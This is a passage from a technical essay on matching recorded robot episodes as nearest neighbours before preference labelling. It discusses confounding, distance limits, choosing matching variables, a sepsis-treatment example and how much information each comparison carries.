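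*Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2026) notes that a point can be the nearest neighbour of only so many others, because there is limited room around it. This limits how often one episode can recur. With *k* variables, the number is at most 3 to the power *k*. The limit is useful for two conditions, where it is 9, but almost useless for ten, where it is 59,049. A designer who matches on many conditions should therefore cap how often each episode is reused.

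Trajectories can also be put in groups of more than two. *Statistical matching and subclassification with a continuous dose* (2020) describes such a method, called full matching, for people with different treatment doses. For trajectories, the judge could rank three or four reaches to similar targets, and each ranking would supply several comparisons.

Reuse also complicates testing. If the same episode appears in both a training pair and a test pair, the reward model may score well on the test pair because it was trained on that episode. The designer should split the episodes into training and test sets before pairing them within each set. Tien and colleagues did this, although they reused trajectories as much as possible within the training set.

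### The cost of the search

Comparing every episode with every other requires computing *N*(*N* − 1)/2 distances. That is about half a million for 1,000 episodes and about 50 million for 10,000, which an ordinary computer can handle in seconds if each episode has only a few conditions. For 100,000 episodes it is about 5 billion, and the designer needs a more efficient method.

A ball tree can speed up the nearest-neighbour search. It sorts the points into nested groups of neighbours, so the search can skip whole groups that are too far away. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) uses a ball tree to look up the nearest state among all those in a set of recordings. When episodes are matched on few conditions, the time for the whole search grows only slightly faster than the number of episodes. The tree loses much of this advantage with many conditions, because the search can skip fewer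 groups.

Sorting episodes into buckets and pairing them within each bucket takes even less computation. You and Du (2026), in *TwinJEPA*, do this to find different actions taken in similar states. They divide each number by a chosen width and round the result. With a width of 0.3 metres, the six targets in the first example would produce the same two pairs as before. However, targets at 0.4 and 0.5 metres would fall into different buckets despite being only 0.1 metres apart. *The Pairwise Matching Design is Optimal under Extreme Noise and Assignments* (2024) sorts *n* people into √*n* groups by rank and pairs them at random within each group. At most one person per group is left over, so 10,000 people leave no more than 100. The method pairs these leftovers at random, but a designer worried about confounding would do better to drop them.

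Optimal pairing takes much longer, because the running time of standard algorithms grows roughly with the cube of the number of episodes. The distance limit also helps here by removing most of the possible pairs before the optimisation starts. *MultiObjMatch* (2024), which describes matching software, notes that one existing package uses a limit to greatly speed up optimal matching.

For most designers, though, the main limit is the judge's time. Christiano and colleagues used 700 pairs per robot task, and choosing that many good pairs takes very little computing time compared with the time people spend watching them.

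### The error that remains within a pair

Two targets that differ by 0.1 metres still differ, so neighbour pairing reduces the effect of task conditions without removing it. As before, let $g(c)$ be whatever the conditions $c$ add to the judge's score. Suppose $g$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between conditions. If the distance limit is $\ell$, the error in the log-odds for a pair is

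$$|g(c_A) - g(c_B)| \;\le\; L \, d(c_A, c_B) \;\le\; L\,\ell$$

The first inequality is the assumption about the judge, and the second holds because the designer rejects all pairs beyond the limit. When averaged over many pairs, the error is at most $L$ times the average distance. Che and colleagues prove the corresponding result for treatment effects. If the expected outcome changes by at most λ per unit of distance and every match lies within *c*, the bias of the estimate is at most λ*c*. *Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* starts from the same inequality for a single match.

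In the smooth-and-jerky example, the judge subtracts 1 point per metre, so $L$ is 1. A limit of 0.3 metres keeps the log-odds for smooth movement between 0.7 and 1.3, around the true value of 1. The judge then prefers smooth movement between 67% and 79% of the time, instead of 73%. Any limit below 1 metre guarantees that the log-odds have the right sign.

A designer usually won't know $L$, but can estimate it roughly by asking a few extra questions. For example, the judge could compare two arms that move equally well towards targets 1 metre apart. If the judge prefers the arm with the nearer target 73% of the time, $L$ is about 1.

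The bound describes the worst case, in which the smooth episode's target is always farther away by the full 0.3 metres. Usually the error is much smaller. Suppose the share of smooth reaches rises steadily from 20% for targets at 1 metre to 80% at 3 metres. In a pair with targets at 1.85 and 2.15 metres, one episode smooth and the other jerky, the smooth one has the farther target 59% of the time, so its target is only about 5 centimetres farther away on average. The error in the log-odds is then about 0.05 instead of 0.3. Halving the gap between the targets cuts this error to about a quarter, because both the gap and the smooth episode's tendency to have the farther target shrink.

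The limit should therefore be stricter when there are more labels. With 100 labels on pairs that compare smooth with jerky movement, the estimated log-odds has a standard error of about 0.23 from chance alone, so removing an error of 0.05 makes little difference. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.02, and a tighter limit becomes worthwhile.

All of this assumes that the effect of the conditions changes gradually. This assumption fails if the arm can reach only 2 metres, since targets at 1.9 and 2.1 metres are close together but the arm can touch only the nearer one. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* gives a similar example of two nearby positions on opposite sides of a barrier. The bound also covers only the conditions used to calculate the distance. As *MultiObjMatch* points out, matching can correct only for recorded differences. If one arm had a worn motor and nobody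 recorded it, pairing by target would not correct for it.

### Checking the balance of conditions

In a medical study, a balance check compares the treated people with their matched controls. If the two groups have the same average age, age can't explain a difference in their health. Preference pairs have no treated group, so the designer has to form the two groups using a feature of the behaviour that the reward model might learn. For smoothness, the designer puts the smoother episode of each pair in one group and the jerkier one in the other, then compares the groups' average target distance.

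Before matching, the average targets of the smooth and the jerky episodes in the earlier example were 1.2 metres apart. The standard deviation within each group was 0.8 metres, so the groups differed by 1.5 standard deviations. Statisticians often treat a difference above 0.1 standard deviations as a warning. The designer should repeat the check for every feature that might matter, such as speed or the size of the joint movements, because pairs that balance the target's distance between smooth and jerky episodes may not balance it between fast and slow ones.

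Equal averages don't guarantee similar pairs when there are several conditions. If the arm also carries a load, the smooth episodes might combine near targets with heavy loads and far targets with light ones, while the jerky episodes do the opposite. Both groups then have the same average distance and load, but no smooth episode resembles any jerky one. Che and colleagues use such examples to argue for checking each match. They prove that if every match lies within the limit, the averages can't differ by more than the limit either, so a limit on each pair protects against both problems.

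For conditions that the distance includes, the check mostly confirms that the code works and that small differences aren't all in the same direction. It is more informative about conditions that the designer left out. If the smoother episodes are mostly recent recordings, for instance, something else about the robot may have changed over time, and the distance should include the date or whatever it stands for.

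After collecting the labels, the designer can run another check by training a model to predict them from the differences in conditions alone. If the model does clearly better than chance on new pairs, the conditions either still influence the judge or are still linked to the behaviour. A tighter limit may help in either case.

### What is lost with the unpaired episodes

The two episodes left unpaired in the first example have the farthest targets. The average distance to the target is 1.15 metres across all six episodes but only 0.6 metres across the four paired ones, none of which has a target beyond 1 metre. A reward model trained on these pairs has to extrapolate the judge's preferences to long reaches. If the judge likes caution near the target and speed over long distances, the model learns only the preference for caution.

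Che and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of what a study estimates. When the statistician drops treated people who have no close match, the study estimates the average effect among those who remain, which may differ from the effect among everyone treated. Tightening the limit on match distance makes the estimate more accurate, but for a narrower group.

One suggestion is to keep everyone by widening the limit for each hard-to-match person to at least the distance to the nearest control. Episodes E and F would then pair at 0.7 metres. The width of each limit indicates how much to trust the match, and the statistician can plot how the estimate changes as the worst matches are removed. A designer could similarly compare a reward model fitted with the distant pairs to one fitted without them. Often it is simpler to record a few more reaches to targets around 1.9 and 2.6 metres.

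Stronger confounding makes the loss worse. Suppose the smooth-and-jerky example has 1,000 episodes, 500 of each style. Far targets appear in 400 smooth episodes and 100 jerky ones, and near targets in 100 smooth episodes and 400 jerky ones. Without reuse, the designer can form at most 200 pairs that match a smooth episode with a jerky one that has the same target. The other 600 episodes can pair only with episodes of their own style, and those pairs provide no information about smoothness. If 95% of smooth episodes had far targets and 95% of jerky ones had near targets, the number of useful pairs would fall to 50.

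### The Dual-Feedback Actor

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dual-Feedback Actor, a method that uses a nearest-neighbour search to create preferences during reinforcement learning. It compares single actions instead of whole trajectories and creates these preferences without human input.

The agent keeps a replay buffer, which is a store of the states it has visited and the actions it took there. At each update, the algorithm draws 256 states from the buffer. For each state $s$, the first candidate is the action $a$ that the agent took there. The second is the action $a'$ stored at the nearest other state in the buffer by Euclidean distance. A neural network estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the algorithm labels $a$ as the better action if

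$$Q(s, a) > Q(s, a')$$

Otherwise it labels $a'$ as better. The policy then learns to make the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reward model.

Both values refer to the original state $s$, so the algorithm compares the two actions under identical conditions, even if the neighbour is far away. The neighbour supplies only an alternative action. At worst, a poor match supplies one that makes little sense in $s$. The method therefore needs no distance limit to keep its comparisons fair. A judge who watches two recorded episodes doesn't see identical conditions, because each arm appears with its own target, so the method's results provide little evidence of how well a distance limit works for trajectories.

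Khorasani and colleagues compared the Dual-Feedback Actor with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from numerical rewards, on six simulated control tasks. They ran both for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The Dual-Feedback Actor matched or exceeded soft actor-critic on walking, hopping, swimming and humanoid robots. It also learned to drive a car out of a valley, where they found no settings that worked for soft actor-critic. Its learning curves were smoother, which they attribute to the preference pairs.

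No ablation isolates the neighbour step. Such an ablation would need to replace the neighbour's action with one from a random state, or with a fresh action from the policy, and keep everything else the same. The researchers' proof that the preference loss leads to the same policy as soft actor-critic doesn't cover the neighbour step either, because it assumes that the pairs contain all actions equally often, whereas actions from neighbouring states are the ones the agent tends to take in such situations. Khorasani and colleagues suggest reweighting the pairs to come closer to meeting this assumption.

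They also tested the method on trajectory preferences in a grid world, where it did better than methods that train a reward model first. Simulated judges labelled the pairs by voting according to the true reward, and the pairs did not come from a neighbour search.

The search slows the algorithm down. With a buffer of 20,000 states, each update requires computing about 5 million distances. Ten million steps of the pendulum task took 8 hours, compared with 6.5 for soft actor-critic, and the swimming task took 9 hours, compared with 8.

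### Tests of neighbour pairing

No published study seems to have paired recorded episodes by nearest neighbours before a person or a model labelled them, or compared such pairs with random ones. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, covers choosing pairs at random, by disagreement among several reward models, by one model's uncertainty, and by uncertainty combined with variety. None of these methods takes the task conditions into account.

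Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) do something similar for language models in *Relative Preference Optimization*. They compare a preferred answer with the rejected answer to the same prompt and with rejected answers to other prompts. They give more weight to comparisons between more similar prompts instead of setting a distance limit. When the prompts differ, the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. They argue that this part differs little between similar prompts, which is the same reasoning as in the bound on the remaining error. They report that weighting by similarity brought the models closer to human preferences. However, nobody judged answers to different prompts against each other, and an answer rejected for one prompt was counted as worse than the preferred answer to another.

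Among robotics work, You and Du come closest to this procedure. From a fixed set of recordings, they take two moments at which the robot was in nearly the same state but acted differently. They score both outcomes under the same goal, chosen from a set of candidates because it separates the two outcomes most. Matching the states controls for the starting conditions, and sharing the goal controls for the rest. As with the Dual-Feedback Actor, the labels come from a reward function, not a judge. The system uses the labels alongside its usual training to improve its internal representation of states, not to learn a reward.

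The added comparisons raised average performance on all the benchmarks where the system received state vectors, though often by less than the variation between runs. For each of two mazes, You and Du trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross the maze using two kinds of recordings. The average success rate over these four settings rose from 50.1% to 52.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −2.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The clearest gain was on a set of movement tasks for another four-legged robot, where the average return rose from 559 to 600 and improved in all five runs. Results were mixed when the system worked from images.

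You and Du also varied the bucket width for this maze-crossing robot. Over three to five runs per setting, the robot succeeded in 76.7% of trials at half the default width, 76.0% at the default and 78.0% at double the default. In a simpler maze, with only two runs per setting, the success rate ranged from 6% to 13% without a clear pattern. Looser matching therefore did no visible harm within this range. The baseline in the main experiments received no comparisons at all, so the gains could come from comparing actions in general. Measuring what the matching adds would require a version that compares actions from randomly chosen states.

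## What to match on and how to measure distance

Pairing makes two episodes alike only in the variables that go into the distance, whatever the algorithm and distance limit, so the designer has to choose those variables and how much to weight each one.

### Before and after the first action

The main rule is to match on what was fixed before the agent acted and to leave out whatever its actions caused. The rule comes from studies of medical and social treatments. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, advises researchers to include variables liberally, because omitting an important confounder can bias the result badly, whereas including an irrelevant variable usually reduces precision only slightly. The exception is any variable the treatment may have affected. A study of a blood-pressure drug that paired treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure a month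 after treatment began would remove most of the effect it set out to measure.

For trajectories, the agent's behaviour takes the place of the treatment. Suppose a judge scores a reaching episode as 1 if the arm reaches its target and 0 if it stops half a metre short, minus the target's distance in metres. The designer has four episodes:

| Episode | Target distance | Final gap to target | Judge's score |
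|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | 0 m | 0 |
| B | 1 m | 0.5 m | −1 |
| C | 3 m | 0 m | −2 |
| D | 3 m | 0.5 m | −3 |

Matching on the target's distance pairs A with B and C with D. One arm in each pair reached its target and the other didn't, and the judge prefers the successful arm 73% of the time. Matching on the final gap pairs A with C and B with D. In each of these pairs, both arms succeeded or both failed, so the labels contain no information about the value of reaching the target. The targets still differ by 2 metres, and the judge prefers the arm with the nearer one 88% of the time, so the labels reflect target distance, which is the confounder.

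When an episode succeeds, its final observation often shows the goal. *RDD* (2025), a method for splitting long robot demonstrations into sub-tasks, therefore describes each sub-task by its first and last images. This makes sense for demonstrations, which normally succeed. In a failed episode, the last image shows where the arm ended up, which may be far from the goal.

The same problem arises with a different measurement in Chen and colleagues' work on a running robot, where a language model had to compare the robot's actual velocity with the commanded one at each step. Suppose one robot is told to run at 1 metre per second and does so exactly, while another is told to run at 2 metres per second and reaches only 1. A search on achieved speed would treat these two as perfect neighbours, whereas a search on the command would compare each robot with others given the same command.

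A condition can depend on earlier episodes and still be suitable for matching, as long as it is fixed before the episode being judged begins. When Chen and colleagues trained policies on uneven ground, they made the terrain harder only once the policy had succeeded at the current level. The terrain level therefore depends on past behaviour, but it is set before the next episode. It is also a confounder, because more skilful policies run on harder ground. If the judge sees only a short clip, the condition must be fixed before the clip's first action. A robot arm's pose at that moment can be used for matching even though it results from earlier movements, because the judge isn't rating those movements.

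Some variables, such as battery charge, change during the episode both with time and with how hard the arm works. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) describes the dilemma in comparisons of groups over time: if a characteristic develops differently in the two groups, matching on its initial value isn't enough, but matching on later values may remove part of the effect. Stuart advises leaving such a variable out of the matching and including it in the model that analyses the outcomes. The designer can match on a gust of wind, even though it comes after the first action, because the arm didn't cause it.

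### Start states, end states and the regret model

There is nevertheless a theoretical reason to want two segments to end in the same state, which has to do with what judges weigh. The usual reward model assumes that they go by partial return, the total reward collected in a segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox and colleagues, proposes that they go by regret instead. For a segment $\sigma$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, with no chance involved, regret is

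$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is again the most reward an agent could collect from state $s$ onwards. The log-odds of preferring $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ are then $\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)$.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so $V^*(s_0)$ is −5. In one segment, it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that judges will split evenly. But the first segment ends in a state worth −3 and the second in a state worth −7. Their regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the first.

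In the preferences about the delivery van, regret predicted people's answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret did modestly better than partial return, but neither model comes close to explaining every choice.

Subtracting one regret from the other shows what matching does:

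$$\begin{aligned}\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1) ={}& \Big[\sum r(\sigma_1)-\sum r(\sigma_2)\Big]\\ &+ \Big[V^*(\text{end}_1)-V^*(\text{end}_2)\Big]\\ &- \Big[V^*(\text{start}_1)-V^*(\text{start}_2)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

If the segments start in the same state, the last bracket is zero. If they also end in the same state, the middle bracket is zero too, and only the difference in partial return remains. The two models then predict the same preferences, so the designer doesn't need to know which model the judge follows.

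This holds only when outcomes are deterministic. In general, each step's regret is $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, where $Q^*$ is the reward the agent could expect after taking that action, regardless of what actually happened. If two robot arms start and finish in the same states and collect the same reward, but one had a 50% chance of hitting an obstacle and missed it, their partial returns are equal but the arm that risked the collision has higher regret.

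Matching on end states would break the main rule, since where a segment ends is a result of what the agent did. Comparing whole episodes avoids this conflict. No reward remains once an episode is over, so $V^*(\text{end})$ is zero wherever the arm stopped, and the designer has to match only the start. Knox and colleagues point out this special case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories for a similar reason. Its simulated judges go by the sum of rewards, which would imitate people poorly on short segments, and calculating regret in its more realistic tasks would take a lot of compute. The drawback is that a label on a whole episode doesn't show which moments led to it.

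When clips last one or two seconds, the end state and the judge's beliefs about it both matter. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model assumes the judge understands the environment. For example, a judge may prefer a robot to move left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, beside a treasure. A designer who fits the regret model to this preference concludes that the left edge is rewarding. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its rewards plus the judge's estimate of what will follow, and learn the two parts separately. When two segments start in the same state and the environment is deterministic, their model differs from regret only in using the judge's estimate in place of the true $V^*(\text{end})$. Matching start states therefore removes one source of disagreement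 between the models, but it can't correct a judge's mistaken expectations.

### Goals that the observations don't show

Matching the first observation works for *Reacher* because the observation includes the target's coordinates. Many robots receive their goal separately from the observation. If one episode began with a spoken instruction to put a wine bottle on a rack and another with an instruction to move something else in the same kitchen, the first camera images could be nearly identical, and a distance limit would not exclude the pair.

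Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, measured how often this happens. They studied a robot control system that looks up recorded demonstrations resembling its current view and uses them as a guide. The system measures resemblance with DINOv2, a neural network that converts each image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that similar images get similar lists. Li and colleagues mixed 20 demonstrations of one task with 20 of another, then counted how many of the five nearest to each test scene came from the right task.

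For two pairs of tasks that looked different, all five nearest demonstrations came from the right task in all 40 scenes. For a pair of tasks that shared a scene and differed only in the goal, an average of 2.5 of the five came from the right task in one direction and 2.4 in the other, about what picking at random would give. In the wine-bottle task, the nearest demonstration belonged to the other task in 57.5% of scenes. Pairing episodes this way would mix the two goals in about half of the pairs, even though the matches would look excellent by distance.

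The remedy is to record the goal as a separate condition. For a spoken instruction, the designer can use what Stuart calls exact matching, which sets the distance to zero if two values are the same and to infinity if they differ. The nearest-neighbour search then runs separately within each instruction. The designer first has to assign the same code to different wordings of the same request. The goal is usually already on record, because judges need to know what the robot was asked to do to rate it properly. If it isn't, someone has to watch the episodes and write it down.

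Li and colleagues' count is also a good test of any proposed distance. The designer takes some episodes with known goals, finds each one's nearest neighbours and checks how many share its goal. This requires no preference labels or new episodes.

### Units and weights

Once the conditions are recorded, the designer has to combine them into a single distance, and the choice of units can change which episode is the nearest neighbour. Suppose an arm reaches for a target 1.0 metre away with a load of 200 grams. A second episode has a target at 1.1 metres and a load of 300 grams, and a third has a target at 2.0 metres and a load of 201 grams. In metres and grams, the straight-line distance from the first episode is 100 to the second and 1.4 to the third, so the third is nearest. In metres and kilograms, the distances are 0.14 and 1.0, so the second is nearest.

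A standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which Stuart gives as

$$D_{ij} = (X_i - X_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (X_i - X_j)$$

Here $X_i$ is the list of conditions for episode $i$, and $\Sigma$ contains their variances and covariances. With a single condition, the distance is the squared difference divided by the variance, so the units cancel. With several, it also avoids counting the same difference twice when two conditions rise and fall together. Stuart reports that it works quite well with fewer than eight variables, but less well with more variables or when they are far from normally distributed.

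A condition's variance in the recordings may have little to do with how much the condition matters. If the loads differed by a few grams while the targets differed by metres, the Mahalanobis distance would count a difference of a few grams as much as one of a metre or so. Che and colleagues divide by the largest acceptable difference, which requires the designer to decide what matters. Ideally, each weight would reflect how much the judge's score changes with that condition. Angles need separate treatment because directions of 1 and 359 degrees are only 2 degrees apart. *Reacher* handles this by recording sines and cosines.

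One could also match on an estimate of $g(c)$, the amount that the conditions add to the judge's score. This is the equivalent for trajectories of the *prognosis scores* that Stuart describes, which reduce many variables to one by predicting each person's outcome without treatment. However, the designer must collect some labels before pairing, which weakens the separation between choosing the questions and seeing the answers. The method could also pair tasks that are equally difficult but require quite different movements, such as one with a heavy load and a near target and another with a light load and a far target.

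### Images

Comparing images pixel by pixel gives lighting too much influence. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, where the target is a 5 by 5 patch 100 levels brighter than the background. If the room gets slightly lighter and every pixel rises by 10 levels, the distance between the old and new images is √(10,000 × 10²) = 1,000. If the target moves elsewhere instead, 25 pixels darken and 25 brighten by 100 levels each, and the distance is only √(50 × 100²) ≈ 707. The search would therefore pair two episodes with different targets before two with slightly different lighting. The distance is also 707 whether the target moves by 6 pixels or by 80, so it doesn't show which targets are near each other.

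Learned embeddings are usually less sensitive to brightness and better at recognising objects, but they aren't trained to measure differences in difficulty. In Li and colleagues' study, the embeddings confused goals in a shared scene and were also of little use for predicting which demonstrations would help within a task. Across 19 tasks, the robot succeeded in 55.7% of episodes when it had the five demonstrations most similar to its starting view, 55.5% when it had five at random, and 66.4% when demonstrations were chosen by measured usefulness. These figures are weaker evidence about pairing than the count of shared goals, because a demonstration can match a scene well and still be a poor example to imitate. However, they suggest that a designer shouldn't assume visual similarity captures what matters in a task.

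If the target is visible in the first image, matching on its coordinates is better than matching on the whole image. Lighting is fixed before the arm moves, so the main rule allows matching on it. The distance should include lighting if it affects the judge, for example when glare hides the fingertip, or if it affects a robot that steers by camera.

### The number of conditions

Each extra condition makes close neighbours harder to find. Stuart cites a 1947 study of 671 treated and 523 untreated people in which only 23 pairs matched exactly on six characteristics.

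To see why, put each of $k$ conditions on a scale from 0 to 1 and spread $n$ episodes evenly over the possible combinations. A box that contains one episode on average has a volume of $1/n$, so each side has length

$$n^{-1/k}$$

The distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks at about the same rate. Halving it takes $2^k$ times as many episodes.

| Conditions | Side of the box with 1,000 episodes | Increase in data that halves it | Episodes for a side of 0.1 |
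|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 2 times | 10 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 4 times | 100 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 32 times | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | about 1,000 times | 10 billion |
| 20 | 0.71 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ |

With 20 conditions, the box around an episode has to span 71% of the range of every condition before we can expect it to contain one other episode, so the nearest neighbour is a very poor match.

Abadie and Imbens (2006), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, showed that the error of a matching estimate doesn't always shrink as fast as ordinary sampling error, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the bias from imperfect matches can fall more slowly. Viel, Truquet and Yamane (2025), in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching*, bound this bias by a multiple of $n^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the number of conditions, if the outcome changes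 gradually with the conditions. Under stronger smoothness assumptions the rate improves to $n^{-2/k}$, because the errors from neighbours on opposite sides of a point nearly cancel. The bias then shrinks at least as fast as the sampling error for up to four conditions. The improvement also requires the range of conditions to have a reasonably regular boundary, because a point at the edge has neighbours on only one side.

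Preference learning has an advantage over a medical study here because a simulator can produce 100,000 episodes for a judge who will label 700 pairs. The sampling error still depends on the number of labels, but the extra episodes reduce the distance between neighbours, which makes five conditions manageable. With 20 conditions, the extra episodes would shrink the side of the box only from 0.71 to 0.56.

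For matching, the number of ways the conditions vary matters, and it can be far smaller than the number of values in an observation. A *Reacher* observation has ten values, but the joints always start in nearly the same pose, so almost all the variation in the first observation comes from the target's two coordinates. An image embedding may have hundreds of values that vary with the camera, the background and the time of day. When the sample is too small to match on every variable, Stuart recommends giving priority to those related to the outcome. For trajectories, these are the conditions that might change the judge's answer.

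### Patients who can't be treated twice

A robot's designer can fill gaps in the data by recording more episodes, or even start two policies from the same state, but doctors can't return a patient to the moment of admission and try another treatment. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had to learn a reward from existing records of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each trajectory covers up to 72 hours of a patient's condition and treatment in four-hour steps. The treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The main data come from 25,370 stays in the intensive care unit (ICU) of a hospital in Boston.

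Tan and colleagues used a language model to score the course of each patient's illness from the discharge summary, from 1, for a sudden and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. The model also rated how much the summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. Tan and colleagues then sampled pairs of patients whose scores differed by at least a set minimum, and counted the higher-scoring trajectory as preferred. They gave more weight to pairs with larger differences in score and more informative summaries. They do not describe matching patients on how ill they were.

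This leaves room for confounding. A mildly ill patient who needs few drugs and recovers will be preferred to a severely ill one who receives high doses and dies, so a reward model could learn that high doses are bad. Tan and colleagues measure severity with the SOFA score, which rises as more organs fail. In their regressions, with the other variables held constant, each extra point at baseline was associated with about 12% higher odds of death and with higher doses of vasopressors.

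Two features of the study reduce the problem. First, the scoring instructions partly account for severity. A death from overwhelming illness gets a 2 instead of a 1, and dialysis that began before admission doesn't automatically lower the score. Second, the reward model receives 48 readings at each step, including SOFA and blood lactate, so it can partly distinguish a very sick patient from a badly treated one, although treatment also changes those readings. Three clinicians who scored 150 of the summaries agreed with the language model almost as closely as with each other. This shows that the scores are reliable, but it doesn't establish whether the pairs are fair.

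Tan and colleagues adjusted for severity only when they evaluated the finished policies. They tested whether patients did better when their doctors' decisions had been closer to the policy's, controlling for age, baseline SOFA, other illnesses, lactate, mechanical ventilation and the shock index (heart rate divided by blood pressure). On average, these patients did do better and had, for example, more days free of organ support. This adjustment can make the evaluation fairer, but it cannot change the preferences the reward model had already learned from. Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations and acknowledge that some confounding may remain.

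A matched version of the study would pair patients who were similar when the decisions began:

| Patient variable | Suitable for matching? |
|---|---|
| Age, weight and long-term illnesses | Yes, they were there before treatment |
| SOFA, lactate and shock index at baseline | Yes, if measured before the first decision |
| Dialysis at ICU admission | Yes |
| Mechanical ventilation | Only if it began before the first decision |
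| SOFA or lactate a day later | No, treatment may have changed them |
| Total fluids and vasopressors | No, they are the behaviour to be judged |
| Length of ICU stay | No, good treatment can shorten it |
| Dialysis at discharge, discharge destination | No, they are outcomes |

The header given to the language model listed baseline SOFA, length of stay, and dialysis status at admission and at discharge. All four can help score how a case went, but only baseline SOFA and dialysis status at admission should go into the distance. In this cohort, patients who died spent a median of 97 hours in the ICU, compared with 58 for survivors, so matching on length of stay would tend to pair deaths with deaths and recoveries with recoveries. Inclusion criteria need the same caution. Tan and colleagues kept only stays of between 12 hours and 21 days, which excludes some patients partly because of how their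 treatment went.

If the six variables in the evaluation regression were spread evenly, the box for 25,370 patients would have sides of about 0.18, compared with 0.81 for all 48 readings. The real variables are correlated and bunched together, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they are a reason to prefer a short list of baseline variables chosen by clinicians.

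## When paired trajectories are too alike to judge

An agent's behaviour depends on its situation, so two episodes with similar task conditions tend to look alike, and the judge may see almost no difference between them. If the policy and simulator are both deterministic, the same starting conditions always produce the same trajectory, so any preference between two perfectly matched episodes is arbitrary.

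The designer therefore needs recordings in which the arm does different things in the same situation. These recordings can come from two policies, as in Wilson and colleagues' queries, from earlier stages of training, or from a policy that sometimes acts at random, as in Tien and colleagues' recordings. A policy that has settled into one way of reaching produces few useful pairs, no matter how many episodes the designer records.

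### The information in one comparison

The Bradley–Terry model shows how much a label loses when the behaviour is alike. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature, smoothness, now measured on a continuous scale. The reward model multiplies smoothness by a weight $\theta$, which it has to learn from the labels. If two episodes differ in smoothness by $\Delta$, the judge prefers the smoother one with probability

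$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\Delta}}$$

Let $y$ be 1 if the judge chooses the smoother episode and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label, and its first and second derivatives with respect to $\theta$, are

$$\begin{aligned}\ell(\theta) &= y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\\ \ell'(\theta) &= (y-p)\,\Delta\\ \ell''(\theta) &= -p(1-p)\,\Delta^2\end{aligned}$$

The derivatives follow because $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$ as $\theta$ changes. Statisticians call the negative of the second derivative, $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, the *Fisher information*. It measures how sharply the likelihood falls from its peak, and so how precisely the label determines $\theta$. Information adds up over independent labels, and the standard error of $\theta$ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The second derivative doesn't depend on $y$, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian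 Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes, so a designer with a rough estimate of $\theta$ can calculate a pair's information before asking the judge.

If $\theta$ is 1, the difference in smoothness is also the difference in quality:

| Difference in quality | Judge prefers the better episode | Information per label | Labels needed to equal 100 labels at a difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | 7,900 |
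| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 330 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 100 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 45 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 120 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 4,300 |

Reducing the difference from 1 to 0.1 cuts the information by a factor of nearly 80. The squared difference falls by a factor of 100, and the rise in $p(1-p)$ from 0.197 to 0.249 offsets only a little of that. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, 700 labels were enough for a whole task. If every pair differed by only 0.1, that many labels would give about as much information as 9 labels on pairs that differ by 1.

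Very large differences are also uninformative, because the judge's answer is predictable. The most informative difference is about 2.4, or somewhat less if judges make careless mistakes. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, it is about 2. A difference of 5 then gives only a tenth of the information the table lists for it, because a surprising answer is more likely to be a mistake than evidence about $\theta$.

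### Differences in several features

With several features, $\Delta$ becomes a list of differences and the information becomes a matrix, $p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use this matrix to choose which chatbot answers to compare. They look for pairs whose features differ a lot but whose outcome is still uncertain, because a predictable outcome adds little information, as when a world chess champion beats a beginner.

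These two aims conflict when there is only one feature, but they needn't when there are more. Suppose smoothness and speed both have a weight of 1, and one arm is smoother by 3 while the other is faster by 3. The judge is equally likely to choose either arm, and the matrix entry for smoothness is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, about five times the highest value in the table above. However, this pair only shows how the judge trades smoothness against speed, because doubling both weights wouldn't change those odds. The designer also needs pairs that differ in other combinations of features, such as one arm being both smoother and faster. Features that are the same in both episodes still cancel, so the label gives no information about their weights.

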